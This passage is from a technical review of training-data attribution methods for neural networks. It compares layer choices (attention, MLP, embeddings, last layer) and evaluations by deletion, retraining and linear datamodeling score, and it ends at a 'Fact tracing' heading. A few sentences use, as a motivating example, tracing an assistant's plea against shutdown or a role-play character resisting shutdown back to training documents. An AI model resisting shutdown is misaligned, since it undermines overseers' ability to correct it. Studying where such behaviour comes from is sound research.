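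The only direct measurement here of the loss from leaving out attention comes from a model with under two million analysed weights, and the loss was moderate. I wouldn't use it to predict whether the loss would be larger or smaller in large models. Grosse and colleagues found that the distribution of influence across layers changed noticeably between models with 810 million and 52 billion weights, and the balance between attention and MLP weights could change too.

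### Newer comparisons that include attention

Newer work has included attention in the scores more often, but has mostly made other comparisons. Kowal and colleagues, who used attention weights to score documents in their main experiments, tested how many layers they needed by comparing scores from evenly spaced layers with scores from a fuller set. The correlations were mostly above 0.9, but for bad medical advice and wrong maths answers they fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 when the researchers kept only every fifth or sixth layer.

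At a correlation of 0.65, the two rankings' top tens would share only about one document on average, assuming both scores were normally distributed over 10,000 documents. This small overlap matters little for filtering datasets like these, where half the documents are harmful, but it matters a lot for tracing one answer to a few sources.

The results above 0.9 are encouraging for researchers who can't use every layer. Evenly spaced layers include some from every depth, so they should avoid the worst problem with using a single third of the model. Neighbouring layers may also respond to similar documents, in which case skipping some of them loses little. But the drop on two of the datasets means a spacing that works for one behaviour may not work for another.

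*LAYERIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) computed a separate influence score for each transformer block of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, taking attention and MLP weights together. Within the same model, the distribution of influence across blocks varied with the dataset, which fits the differences between queries that Grosse and colleagues found.

Askari and colleagues then added up each block's positive scores over all the training examples. They used these totals to decide which blocks to prune most heavily and which to give more LoRA adapters, and improved on the best alternative methods by 0.90% and 1.61% respectively. This is modest evidence that influence scores carry useful information about individual layers. It doesn't help much with rankings, because two blocks with the same total could rank the documents in opposite orders. It also can't separate attention from MLP weights, since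 each block contains both.

Askari and colleagues also interpret large scores differently. They take a high total as a sign that a block is undertrained, because training examples can still change it in ways that affect the result. Grosse and colleagues use the same kind of score to study where a model stores information that generalises. The formula is consistent with both explanations. It measures how much the output would change with further training of a layer, which could be large because the layer holds the relevant information or because it hasn't finished learning it.

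#### How much rankings change for other reasons

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that repeating EK-FAC with the same settings on Pythia-2.8B sometimes gave different results. Some variation between runs is expected because EK-FAC estimates curvature from samples. If one run uses only the MLP weights and another uses all the weights, part of the difference between their rankings may therefore be noise of this kind.

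Other changes to the method have almost no effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, applied EK-FAC to all four attention matrices and the feed-forward layers. It compared estimating the curvature matrix from gradients for the words that actually come next in the corpus with estimating it from gradients for words sampled from the model's own predictions. Grosse and colleagues had insisted on sampling, because the shortcut of using the corpus's own words has less favourable mathematical properties.

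The two versions had a rank correlation of 0.998, and 97% of their top 60,000 sentences were the same. The other 3% is about 1,800 sentences, a difference that would be hard to tell from the correlation alone. Still, the result shows how closely two rankings can agree when a change to the method doesn't matter. Kowal and colleagues found much lower correlations, of 0.6 to 0.7, though their models and data were different.

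#### What a better comparison would need

Researchers still use MLP-only scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies the effects of rewriting influential training examples instead of reweighting them, fits EK-FAC only to MLP layers. Ruis and colleagues had justified the same restriction by saying that EK-FAC is "not properly defined" for attention. But they also say they looked at the dense layers within attention, so it is unclear which matrices their scores left out.

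Their objection is partly right, because the attention operation as a whole isn't a matrix multiplication. But EK-FAC does apply to the four matrices inside it, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* shows. The interaction between the query and key matrices is the more serious difficulty. Chen and colleagues kept this interaction by stacking the two matrices. A comparison that gives them separate blocks might underestimate what attention contributes.

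Researchers who compute an EK-FAC score with attention included can get the MLP-only score with almost no extra compute by saving the term for each matrix and adding up only the MLP terms. Both rankings then come from the same gradients and curvature estimates, so noise between runs can't explain a difference. If both rankings had nearly the same top documents for facts, skills and role-play in a large model, that would support MLP-only scoring much better than an average correlation from a tiny model.

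## Deleting examples and retraining

When two rankings from the same model disagree, researchers can test which is better by deleting each ranking's top examples, retraining the model without each set, and comparing how much the output changes. If deleting the top examples by restricted score changes the output as much as deleting the top examples by full score, leaving out weights did little harm.

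Yeh and colleagues (2022) concluded from deletion tests that the last layer, then the usual choice, was a poor place to compute influence and that the word embeddings were much better. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, disputed both their explanation and their choice of layer. Both papers studied fine-tuning because these comparisons take so many training runs. For one of their three datasets, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a model 19,800 times.

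### The argument from cancellation

Training examples often push a weight in opposite directions. If one example pushes it up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5, the weight ends where it started, but a gradient-based score still credits each example with a large effect. Yeh and colleagues call this cancellation. For a group of weights W, they divide the total size of the pushes by the distance the weights moved:

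$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_i\eta_c\,\lVert r_{i,c}\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

Here r_{i,c} is the gradient of training example i on these weights in the model saved at point c of training, and η_c is the learning rate.

They illustrate this with a model whose output is x·w + b, where each training example activates its own feature. Each weight in w therefore affects only one example, while all the examples share the bias b. Suppose b starts at its best value, zero, and stays there because the examples' gradients on it always cancel. The model would work just as well without b, but nearly every example still has a gradient on it, so TracIn links nearly all the examples to one another through b.

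This problem arises partly because TracIn doesn't correct for curvature. With a squared-error loss and N examples, the average loss has N times as much curvature along b as along any one weight in w. An influence function divides by the curvature, which shrinks the term for b by a factor of N relative to the others. The bias example is therefore a weaker objection to EK-FAC scores than to plain dot products.

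Yeh and colleagues tested TracIn with and without biases on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics. Biases made up only 102 of the network's 21,222 weights outside the embeddings, but their gradients were slightly larger in total than those of the other weights. Leaving them out made TracIn much better at choosing examples. Deleting the examples it rated most helpful lowered the probability of the correct topic by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 when biases were included. Deleting those it rated most harmful raised the probability by 4.6 points, compared with 1.1.

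They then scored the examples using one layer at a time, excluding bias parameters. The last two columns give the average change in the probability of the correct topic, in percentage points.

| Weights scored | Cancellation ratio | After deleting the most helpful | After deleting the most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 1,863 | −7.7 | +4.5 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −7.5 | +2.2 |
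| Third layer | 3,126 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −6.5 | +4.6 |

The two later layers had more cancellation, and using them to select examples gave worse results. For harmful examples, the last layer's scores even had the wrong sign, since deleting those examples made the correct answer less likely. Yeh and colleagues also conclude that including the later layers makes attribution worse, because the embeddings alone did better than all the layers together. However, the embeddings did better only for helpful examples, and the two were practically tied for harmful ones.

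Four layers of one small network are too few to show that cancellation was the cause. Gradients also became more alike with depth, with the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rising from 0.035 in the embeddings to 0.23 in the last layer. A layer where all examples have similar gradients would be bad at telling those examples apart, whatever its cancellation ratio.

### What word embeddings can pick up

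Written out, TracIn-WE, the word-embedding score described earlier, is a sum over shared words:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{both texts}}q_w^{\top}r_w$$

Here q_w and r_w are the two texts' gradients on the embedding of word w, and the formula leaves out the sum over saved copies of the model. The embedding table of BERT-base, an older transformer for classifying text, has 23 million weights, but most of them add nothing to the score because a text has gradients only on the words it contains.

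The same word can count for or against a training example because the gradients reflect context, so the formula does more than match keywords. Yeh and colleagues show this with the word "not", in a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. "I do not like him" follows from "I think he is very annoying", and "I do not like to read" follows from "I think reading is very boring". The dot product on "not" was 0.34 for these two examples. It fell to −0.12 when they compared the first with "I do not hate burying myself in books", which contradicts its premise. For an example containing "not only", where the word doesn't negate anything, it was −0.05. The gradients on "not" were about the same size in every example, so the differences came from their directions.

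The sum also shows which words connect two texts. One training comment had a score of −9.2 for a toxic comment, and the word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of that. Its score for another toxic comment was −3.45, nearly all of it from the word "end".

### Deletion results for the embeddings

Yeh and colleagues ran their main tests on BERT models. For each of 40 test comments from a dataset of online comments, some of them toxic, they deleted between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training comments and retrained ten times at each step. Deleting the comments that TracIn rated most helpful lowered the probability of the correct label by an average of 10.0 points when the ratings were computed from the embeddings, and 1.3 points when they were computed from the last layer.

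The difference was larger on MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs. Deleting examples chosen through the embeddings lowered the probability by 19.8 points, while deleting those chosen through the last layer barely changed it. Deleting 60 examples chosen through the embeddings had more effect than deleting 5,000 chosen through the last layer.

Shared vocabulary explains only some of this. As a check, Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer's similarity measure with TF-IDF, a keyword measure that gives rare words more weight. On the toxic comments, this lowered the probability by 6.7 points, more than the last layer did but less than the embeddings. On MNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the right answer, it had almost no effect.

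The last layer did badly because its rankings barely depended on the test comment. Its score multiplies the similarity of the training and test comments' final activations by a term for the model's errors on them, and the error on a training comment is the same for every test comment. On average, 49 of the last layer's top 100 comments were also in the top 100 by error alone, while 22 were in the top 100 by similarity alone. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of the 40 test comments. An influence function on the last layer did no better than TracIn, so correcting for curvature within that layer didn't solve the problem.

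Another experiment tested whether deleting the 50 most harmful training comments and retraining would correct the model's mistakes. This fixed 73% of mistakes when the comments were chosen using the embeddings, and 33% when chosen using the last layer. Retraining without deleting anything fixed 30%, so deleting the comments chosen using the last layer barely helped.

These results are strong evidence against scoring only the last layer, at least for classifiers like these, but weaker evidence for scoring only the embeddings. With RoBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, deleting the examples chosen by embedding scores lowered the probability by only 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The BERT tests included no score from the middle layers or from all the weights, so they don't show how much scoring only the embeddings misses. Only the small convolutional network had an all-layers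 comparison.

### Finding wrong labels in larger models

Vitel and Chhabra compared more layers on newer models:

1. They took up to 4,500 training examples from each of eight tasks in GLUE, a standard set of sentence-classification problems, and flipped 20% of the labels.
2. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral 7B on the noisy data.
3. They scored each training example by its average influence on up to 500 validation examples, using only the word embeddings, the output head or one of four equal groups of attention layers.
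4. They removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on new examples. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

They used TracIn, cosine similarity and DataInf, which adds an approximate curvature correction suited to LoRA adapters.

On Mistral, early and middle layers usually worked best. The best layers beat the worst, which was generally the output head, by 10 to 15%. The middle layers also did well on Qwen. On RoBERTa, the smallest model, DataInf and cosine similarity did best with later layers, while TracIn did best with the embeddings. So Vitel and Chhabra agree that the output head is a bad choice, but they found that the embeddings were usually not the best choice.

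When Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores on Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random. Many examples with flipped labels had high influence scores, so the filter kept them. The researchers suspect the cause is the model's smaller number of layers. They later did somewhat better than random removal by using parts of only two layers, but they had chosen those layers for catching the most flipped labels. Someone with an ordinary dataset wouldn't know which labels were wrong, so they couldn't choose layers this way.

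Even the best layers gave only about a quarter of the possible accuracy gain over random removal. Averaging the published Mistral results over the eight tasks gives an accuracy of 75.7% for DataInf on layers 8–15, the best choice when scores were averaged. Random removal gives 73.6%, and removing every flipped example plus some correct ones gives 81.9%.

#### Did cancellation predict accuracy?

If cancellation makes a layer's scores worse, accuracy after filtering should fall as the cancellation ratio rises. Vitel and Chhabra found little sign of this. The rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, depending on the model and scoring method. The share of flipped labels that a layer caught predicted accuracy better, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 when they averaged the scores in the usual way.

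They also argue that weights with strong cancellation can be useful. Suppose a wrongly labelled example pushes a weight by +1 and a correct example pushes it by −1. The pushes cancel, so the weight stays still, but a query with a gradient of 1 on that weight gives the two examples opposite scores, which separates them perfectly. Deleting one example would let the other move the weight, so the weight can carry real influence even though it doesn't move when both are present.

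This is a good objection to using cancellation as a general rule, though it doesn't show that such weights usually help. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that including them can also make the separation worse.

Vitel and Chhabra also used a different setup from Yeh and colleagues. They measured cancellation in a single saved model rather than over the course of training. More importantly, they froze the word embeddings during fine-tuning, whereas Yeh and colleagues let them change in their main tests. Scores computed from the frozen embeddings estimate the effect of changes that never happened, which may have put the embeddings at a disadvantage.

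#### Averaging and voting

The usual method scores a training example by its average influence over all the validation examples and layers. A few very large values can dominate this average, and positive and negative values can offset each other. Vitel and Chhabra therefore tried voting. They ranked the training examples separately for each validation example and layer. In each ranking, the lowest-ranked training example got k votes, the next got k − 1, and so on down to zero. They then removed the training examples with the most votes in total.

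Voting moved TracIn on Mistral's output head from 12th place to a tie for 1st with ten other combinations of method and layers. The table gives TracIn's accuracy on Mistral, averaged over the eight tasks from the published results.

| Weights scored | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Layers 0–7 | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3% | 78.2% |
| Layers 16–23 | 70.8% | 77.7% |
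| Layers 24–31 | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Output head | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| All layers | 70.2% | 78.3% |

The best and worst rows are 5 points apart with averaging but only about 1 point apart with voting, where every row is well above random removal. Most of TracIn's apparent layer effect on Mistral therefore came from how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores.

Switching from averaging to voting also weakens the case for leaving out weights. With averaging, scoring all the layers is 5 points worse than scoring only layers 0–7, but with voting the gap is 0.3 points. The extra layers apparently contained useful information that averaging had obscured.

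Voting also ignores validation examples the model gets wrong, which could explain some of the gain. But Vitel and Chhabra tested another method that ignores the same examples and averages ranks instead of scores, and it raised the output head's accuracy only from 70.2% to 70.6%. Most of the improvement probably comes from counting only the bottom of each list, where flipped examples are most common.

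The result doesn't hold for every scoring method. With cosine similarity on Mistral, voting generally made the results worse, and the best and worst layers were still nearly 5 points apart. The result also has limited relevance to tracing a single output, because there is only one query and no set of validation examples to combine.

#### Similar accuracy from different examples

Vitel and Chhabra found that scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with one another, although scores from neighbouring layers agreed well. This supports Grosse and colleagues' finding that the top-ranked documents differ with layer depth.

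Scores that agree only weakly can still lead to similar accuracies, as in the voting column, because there are many ways to clean a dataset. In a set of 4,500 examples with 900 flipped labels, the filter removes 1,350. Two scores could each catch 450 of the flipped labels with no overlap in the examples removed. Both would leave wrong labels on 14% of the remaining data, and the retrained models might well be equally accurate.

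The best layers also depended on the task. In another test on Qwen and Mistral, Vitel and Chhabra checked whether scores for a query favoured training instructions of the same kind, such as the same type of grammar or mathematics exercise. Early layers did consistently worse, and results generally peaked around layers 20 to 24, but layers 0–15 had worked best for finding wrong labels on Mistral. A researcher who chooses layers by how well they detect wrong labels could therefore choose the wrong ones for finding related documents.

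### The comparison had no MLP weights

Vitel and Chhabra conclude that "middle attention layers are better estimators for influence" after comparing attention adapters at different depths, the frozen embeddings and the output head. The study put LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer but none on the MLP matrices, so its results don't show whether attention weights are better than MLP weights for estimating influence.

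Within attention, the value adapters were more useful than the query adapters. Each adapter consists of two small matrices applied one after the other, and attribution using the later matrix of the value adapters found the most flipped labels in every model. This fits the earlier point that softmax can shrink the gradients on the query and key matrices but not on the value matrix. If there isn't enough compute for all of attention, this result favors including the value matrices, although adapters trained on 4,500 examples may behave differently from pretrained weights.

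### Deleting examples by a mostly MLP-based score

Ruis and colleagues, who scored documents mainly through MLP weights, used deletion to test whether their scores identify examples that matter. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or subtraction, and on 10,000 from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. They then deleted the examples ranked as most helpful for 50 validation questions, retrained five times and measured accuracy on those 50 questions.

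| Examples deleted | Chosen at random | Chosen by TracIn | Chosen by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from DROP | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 2,000 from DROP | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 2,500 from RACE | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Deleting EK-FAC's top examples lowered accuracy by much more than deleting random examples. This is encouraging because influence functions estimate changes in probability, and a change in probability doesn't always change the answer. EK-FAC beat TracIn at every deletion size except one, where they differed by a single point. But the test had only 50 questions, so each was worth 2 points, and the results varied considerably between training runs.

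As noted earlier, the experiment had no score that fully included attention, so it can't show whether attention would have improved the choice.

### Wrong labels and the sources of pretrained behaviour

A flipped label is unusually easy to recognise from gradients because it pushes the model in the opposite direction from many similar, correctly labelled examples. A score only has to detect that conflict. A document that helped produce a pretrained behaviour usually pushes in the same direction as many others, and the researcher wants to know how much it added. Scores computed from a layer that is good for detecting conflicts could still rank poorly the documents that all contributed.

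One in five labels was also wrong in these experiments, and the filter could remove nearly a third of the data. By contrast, someone tracing an assistant's plea against shutdown is looking for a handful of documents among millions. Yeh and colleagues came closer to this situation by choosing examples for one query at a time and deleting no more than 100 of 50,000 in most tests. They preferred deleting examples to finding wrong labels because deletion measures influence more directly.

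But their success depended heavily on shared words. In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues considered only the 5,000 training comments with the least vocabulary in common with the test comment. When the embeddings could change during training, as in the main tests, no method could find comments whose deletion had the expected effect. With frozen embeddings, the embedding score worked somewhat. Deleting the comments it picked lowered the probability by 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the last layer. For large pretrained models, Grosse and colleagues found that the top documents often shared a theme with the query but few words. A score that does well on toxic comments may miss documents like these. Yeh and colleagues didn't test models that generate text, and they warn that their findings about the last layer may not apply to such models.

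Fine-tuning with adapters also hides the main problem with MLP-only scoring. In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments, only the attention adapters and the output head could learn from the flipped labels, so leaving out the MLP weights lost no information. In pretraining, every weight can learn from a document. Measuring what an MLP-only score misses there would require deleting pretraining documents and retraining the whole model. Ruis and colleagues suggest trying this on part of the pretraining data for a 7-billion-weight model, but describe it as "incredibly computationally expensive".

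## Predicting how retrained models differ

Deleting a method's top examples and retraining tests only the top of its ranking. Researchers can also train many models on random parts of the data, then compare the models trained on an example with those trained without it. This measures the influence of every training example at once, so it can show which influential examples a method fails to rank highly.

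### Retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this approach to test whether the last layer of an image classifier is enough. They trained the same convolutional network 4,000 times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a random 70% of the training images each time. The influence of a training image i on a test image j is then a difference between two success rates:

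$$\text{influence}(i,j)=\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ included}\,]-\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ left out}\,]$$

Feldman and Zhang measured how far a network had memorised a training image by that image's influence on itself. They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,015 pairs, and in most of them the two images looked alike. When they removed the training images in these pairs and retrained the network, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%.

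They then trained one network on all the images, froze everything below the last layer, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images passed the memorisation threshold, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Although 457 pairs still passed the influence threshold, the images in most of them did not look alike.

The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed little of its effect. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The new last layers scored 75.8% on test images, almost the same as the network trained on all the images (75.9%), while whole networks trained on 70% of the images scored 72.3%.

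Feldman and Zhang used retraining to measure what a restricted influence score only estimates, so a better approximation of the curvature wouldn't have fixed the problem. Chance doesn't explain the problem either, because in a check with two separate sets of 2,000 whole networks, about 82% of the pairs found with each set also appeared in the other.

The same problem could affect MLP-only scores, because frozen attention weights would keep whatever they had learned from a document. The size of the effect may be very different, though, because these were image classifiers whose last layer holds only about 1% of the weights, whereas MLP weights make up most of a transformer.

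### How the linear datamodeling score works

Few researchers can train a model 4,000 times. *TRAK* (2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which checks whether the summed influence scores of the documents in each random subset correctly rank the retrained models. LDS needs fewer models because it doesn't measure each example's influence separately.

Suppose there are four training documents, A, B, C and D. A full score gives them the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a restricted score gives them 3, 5, 1 and 0. The table shows the predictions for every pair, along with invented results from retraining.

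| Training documents | Sum of full scores | Sum of restricted scores | Measured probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 8 | 60% |
| A and C | 6 | 4 | 48% |
| A and D | 5 | 3 | 52% |
| B and C | 4 | 6 | 41% |
| B and D | 3 | 5 | 45% |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 30% |

The full score has an LDS of 0.89 for this query, which is the rank correlation between its sums and the measurements. This is slightly below 1 because the models trained with D did better than those trained with C. The restricted score has an LDS of only 0.43 because it also gives B more credit than A. LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so they don't have to be in the right units.

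As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, the LDS assumes that a subset's effect is the sum of its documents' effects. This fails when documents duplicate or complete one another. Suppose A and B both contain the first half of a fact, and C and D both contain the second half. A model learns the fact from four of the six possible pairs, but not from A and B or from C and D. Every document is in two successful pairs and one unsuccessful pair, so each should get the same score, and every pair then has the same predicted effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case, with four subsets that succeed and two that fail. A low LDS can therefore come from summing the scores as well as from bad individual scores.

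### Some parts of a model predict retraining better

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Data Attribution*, used the LDS to compare parts of a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on paintings in two styles, and divided the adapters into 128 groups. They scored the training images using the gradients of one group at a time with D-TRAK, a version of TRAK adapted to diffusion models. TRAK shortens the gradients by random projection and corrects them with a matrix built from the shortened training gradients.

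Li and colleagues report the LDS as a percentage, so a perfect score is 100. The groups averaged 6.8 in one of the blocks that enlarge the image representation and 0.2 in one of the blocks that shrink it. Within attention, the output matrices scored well, averaging about 5, while the query and key matrices that connect the image to the text prompt scored lower. Nief and colleagues found a similar pattern for newly learned facts in language models.

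D-TRAK reached 22.7 on the same dataset with all the groups together, far above the average for even the better blocks. Many groups that predict little alone apparently add useful information when combined, so keeping only the best-scoring block would probably lose much of it.

### Learning how much each part should count

A score doesn't have to either include a group of weights fully or leave it out. Li and colleagues multiply each group's term s_j by an adjustable importance w_j:

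$$\text{score}=\sum_{j}w_j\,s_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

A full score gives every group the same importance, while an MLP-only score gives attention groups zero importance and all MLP groups the same positive importance.

Ideally, researchers would choose the importances that best match the results of retraining, but this would require many retrained models. Li and colleagues instead use the method's own ranking. They assume that the examples at the top are more likely than others to be truly influential, and adjust the importances to make those examples stand out. In the revised version, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2026), they maximise

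$$\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{top }k}\text{score}_n}{\sqrt{\sum_{n}\text{score}_n^{2}}}$$

averaged over many queries. The numerator is the average of the k highest scores, and the denominator is the overall size of all the scores. A group gains importance if the top examples score highly on it while most others score close to zero. The first version also subtracted the average of the k lowest scores, but this didn't consistently help, probably because the lowest scores were mostly noise.

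The revised version also tests language models. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles cut into 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens. They learned the importances from 523 separate sequences and measured the LDS on another 487, using 100 random halves of the training data.

| Method | LDS with equal importance | LDS with learned importance |
|---|---|---|
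| TracIn | 6.31 | 9.23 |
| LoGRA | 11.42 | 12.86 |
| TRAK | 12.69 | 14.63 |
| EK-FAC | 15.14 | 18.33 |

Choe and colleagues developed LoGRA, and the EK-FAC scores here also use its compressed gradients. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so the gains for TracIn and EK-FAC are the clearest.

TracIn improved by 46% and EK-FAC by 21%. TracIn probably has more to gain because it has no curvature correction, so a part of the model with large gradients can dominate the score. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) found such an imbalance on web text, where the output head had by far the largest share of the squared gradient length and each transformer layer had only a few percent. A plain dot product over all the weights could therefore mostly reflect the output head. The paper uses this to argue for attribution through the head,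 but acknowledges that large gradients alone don't guarantee useful retrieval.

Li and colleagues plot the learned importances only for the diffusion model and don't report which GPT-2 layers gained importance, so the result doesn't show whether attention or MLP weights should count for more. They already had the retrained models and a separate score for each group, so they could have computed the LDS of an MLP-only score without any more training by adding up only the MLP groups' scores.

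### How learned importance can reinforce errors

Learning from a method's own ranking can make its mistakes worse. Suppose two groups of weights give three documents these scores:

| Document | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose retraining would show that B matters most, and that A scores highly only because of an error in group 1. With k = 1, the objective is 10/√180 ≈ 0.75 when both groups count equally and 10/√104 ≈ 0.98 when only group 1 counts. The procedure therefore drops group 2, which ranked B first. B's score falls from 8 to 2, while A's stays at 10.

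In the published tests, the gains outweighed any such harm, since the LDS rose on queries not used for learning. It also improved when Li and colleagues added random noise to the group scores during learning. On one image classifier, the results hardly changed until the noise was more than ten times as large as the scores' normal variation. But unlike random noise, systematic errors don't average out over many queries. If long documents always score too highly on one group, the error will favour that group on every query. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the learned importances inherit some of the original method's biases.

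Importances learned on the paintings raised D-TRAK's LDS on a set of anime images from 16.75 to 18.36, slightly more than importances learned on the anime images did. This suggests that some of what the procedure learns is a property of the model. Moving importances between attribution methods was less reliable. Importances learned with three of the four other methods lowered the LDS of DAS, the strongest method on the paintings.

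Li and colleagues also argue that the importances are stable, citing their average cosine similarity of 0.845 across datasets and methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the importances are all positive, and even two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

The results also depend on k. For TracIn on a set of Pokémon images, setting k to 100 lowered the LDS from 9.34 to 6.23, while the best-tuned k raised it to 11.79. The headline results use the best-tuned k, so someone without retrained models to tune k against might gain less.

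### Different weights trace different aspects of an output

The Pokémon dataset contains 600 images, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten artistic styles and ten backgrounds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on it and generated images that combined one of each, such as a watercolour of Eevee in a bamboo forest. For each generated image, they counted the 20 training images of its subject as the sources of the subject, and did the same for style and background. The table shows the percentage of the top ten training images that came from each kind of source, for combinations of categories that they had not used to learn the importances.

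| Importance learned for | Subject sources | Style sources | Background sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal importance) | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% | 98.7% |
| Subject | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% | 99.6% |
| Style | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% | 99.0% |
| Background | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% | 97.7% |

Nearly every image in the top ten matched some aspect of the output, whichever importances the researchers used. Learning importances for the subject therefore replaced style sources with subject sources in the ten available places, rather than removing errors. The choice of layers partly determined which aspect of the output the ranking traced.

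With equal importance, about six of the top ten images were style sources. Someone who wanted to know where the model had learned to draw Eevee would get a misleading list, even though most of the images on it probably contributed to the output. Something similar could happen with language models. If a character in a role-play pleads not to be shut down, one document may have taught the model the character's tone and another the idea of resisting shutdown. Grosse and colleagues got different top documents from different layers for such a query, possibly because those documents contributed to different aspects of the response.

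### Why the full score isn't the truth

Scores that weighted each group by a learned importance predicted the results of retraining better than scores that weighted every group equally. A restricted score that disagrees with the full score could therefore be more accurate, so disagreement alone isn't a reliable measure of distortion.

In the exact influence function, the curvature matrix already determines how much each weight counts, so the formula doesn't need to favour certain layers. Practical scores approximate this formula by ignoring interactions between layers, compressing gradients and estimating curvature from samples. The resulting errors can be larger in some parts of the model than in others.

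A simple model shows when leaving out a group would help. Suppose the group's term is its true effect plus random noise, and both are independent of the other groups. Let s² be the variance of the true effect across documents and n² the variance of the noise. The importance that minimises the average squared error is

$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

Counting the group fully leaves an error of n², and leaving it out leaves an error of s². Leaving it out is therefore better if the noise varies more than the true effect (n² > s²), but some weighting between zero and one is better than either. Hinterleitner and colleagues found the originals of paraphrased texts better with a greedy choice of weight matrices than with the full gradient, which may be partly because their choice removed noisy terms.

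An MLP-only score could improve on the full score in the same way if the attention terms were mostly noise. Justifying it would then require evidence about that noise, which the usual arguments about where models store facts don't provide.

A higher LDS also doesn't prove that a score is more correct in principle. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict changes in a lower bound on the probability of generating an image. On CIFAR-2, a small image dataset, influence scores for this bound had an LDS of 13.6. When they used scores for the training loss to predict the same bound, the LDS rose to 27.1. Learned importances could likewise improve predictions by offsetting some other error in the method, without showing which layers matter most.

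### How low the correlations are

All these correlations are low. Even for the best GPT-2-small result, 18.33, the predicted ranking accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the measured ranking.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the random starting weights and the order in which a model reads the documents, so two models trained on the same documents can differ. To reduce this noise, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) trains several models on each subset and averages their outputs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure the effect of the noise by using one retrained model per subset to predict the average output of others trained on the same subset.

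| Dataset | LDS of one retrained model | LDS of influence scores |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 50.3 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.2 | 22.6 |
| ArtBench | 21.3 | 16.9 |

On ArtBench, a set of paintings, retraining a model was only slightly better than using influence scores, so an LDS of 17 is much better there than it sounds. A perfect score could still beat a single retrained model, which has random variation of its own. Without a similar retraining figure for GPT-2-small, it is hard to judge how much 18.33 could be improved.

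Dataset size may also matter. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced D-TRAK, found lower scores on larger versions of two image datasets and suggests that attribution is harder when there are more examples to choose from.

The LDS also depends little on the top ten documents. Each random half of WikiText-103 contains more than 116,000 sequences, and the prediction adds up all their scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the top ten sequences would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in these sums. Real scores have heavier tails, which would raise that share, but restricting the score to some layers could still change the top ten substantially and leave the LDS almost the same.

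Li and colleagues tested the top of the ranking separately. They gave GPT-2-small one extra training step on the 128 highest-ranked sequences for each query and measured how much more likely the query became. TRAK scored highest at 7.77, compared with 5.54 for EK-FAC, although EK-FAC had the higher LDS. Learned importances raised EK-FAC's score to 6.09 but TRAK's only to 7.88. The method that best predicts how retrained models differ may therefore not be the best at finding the few documents a researcher will read.

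## Finding a source that is already known

Researchers can also test a score on queries whose source they already know. This needs little or no retraining, so comparing many choices of weights is practical.

### Fact tracing

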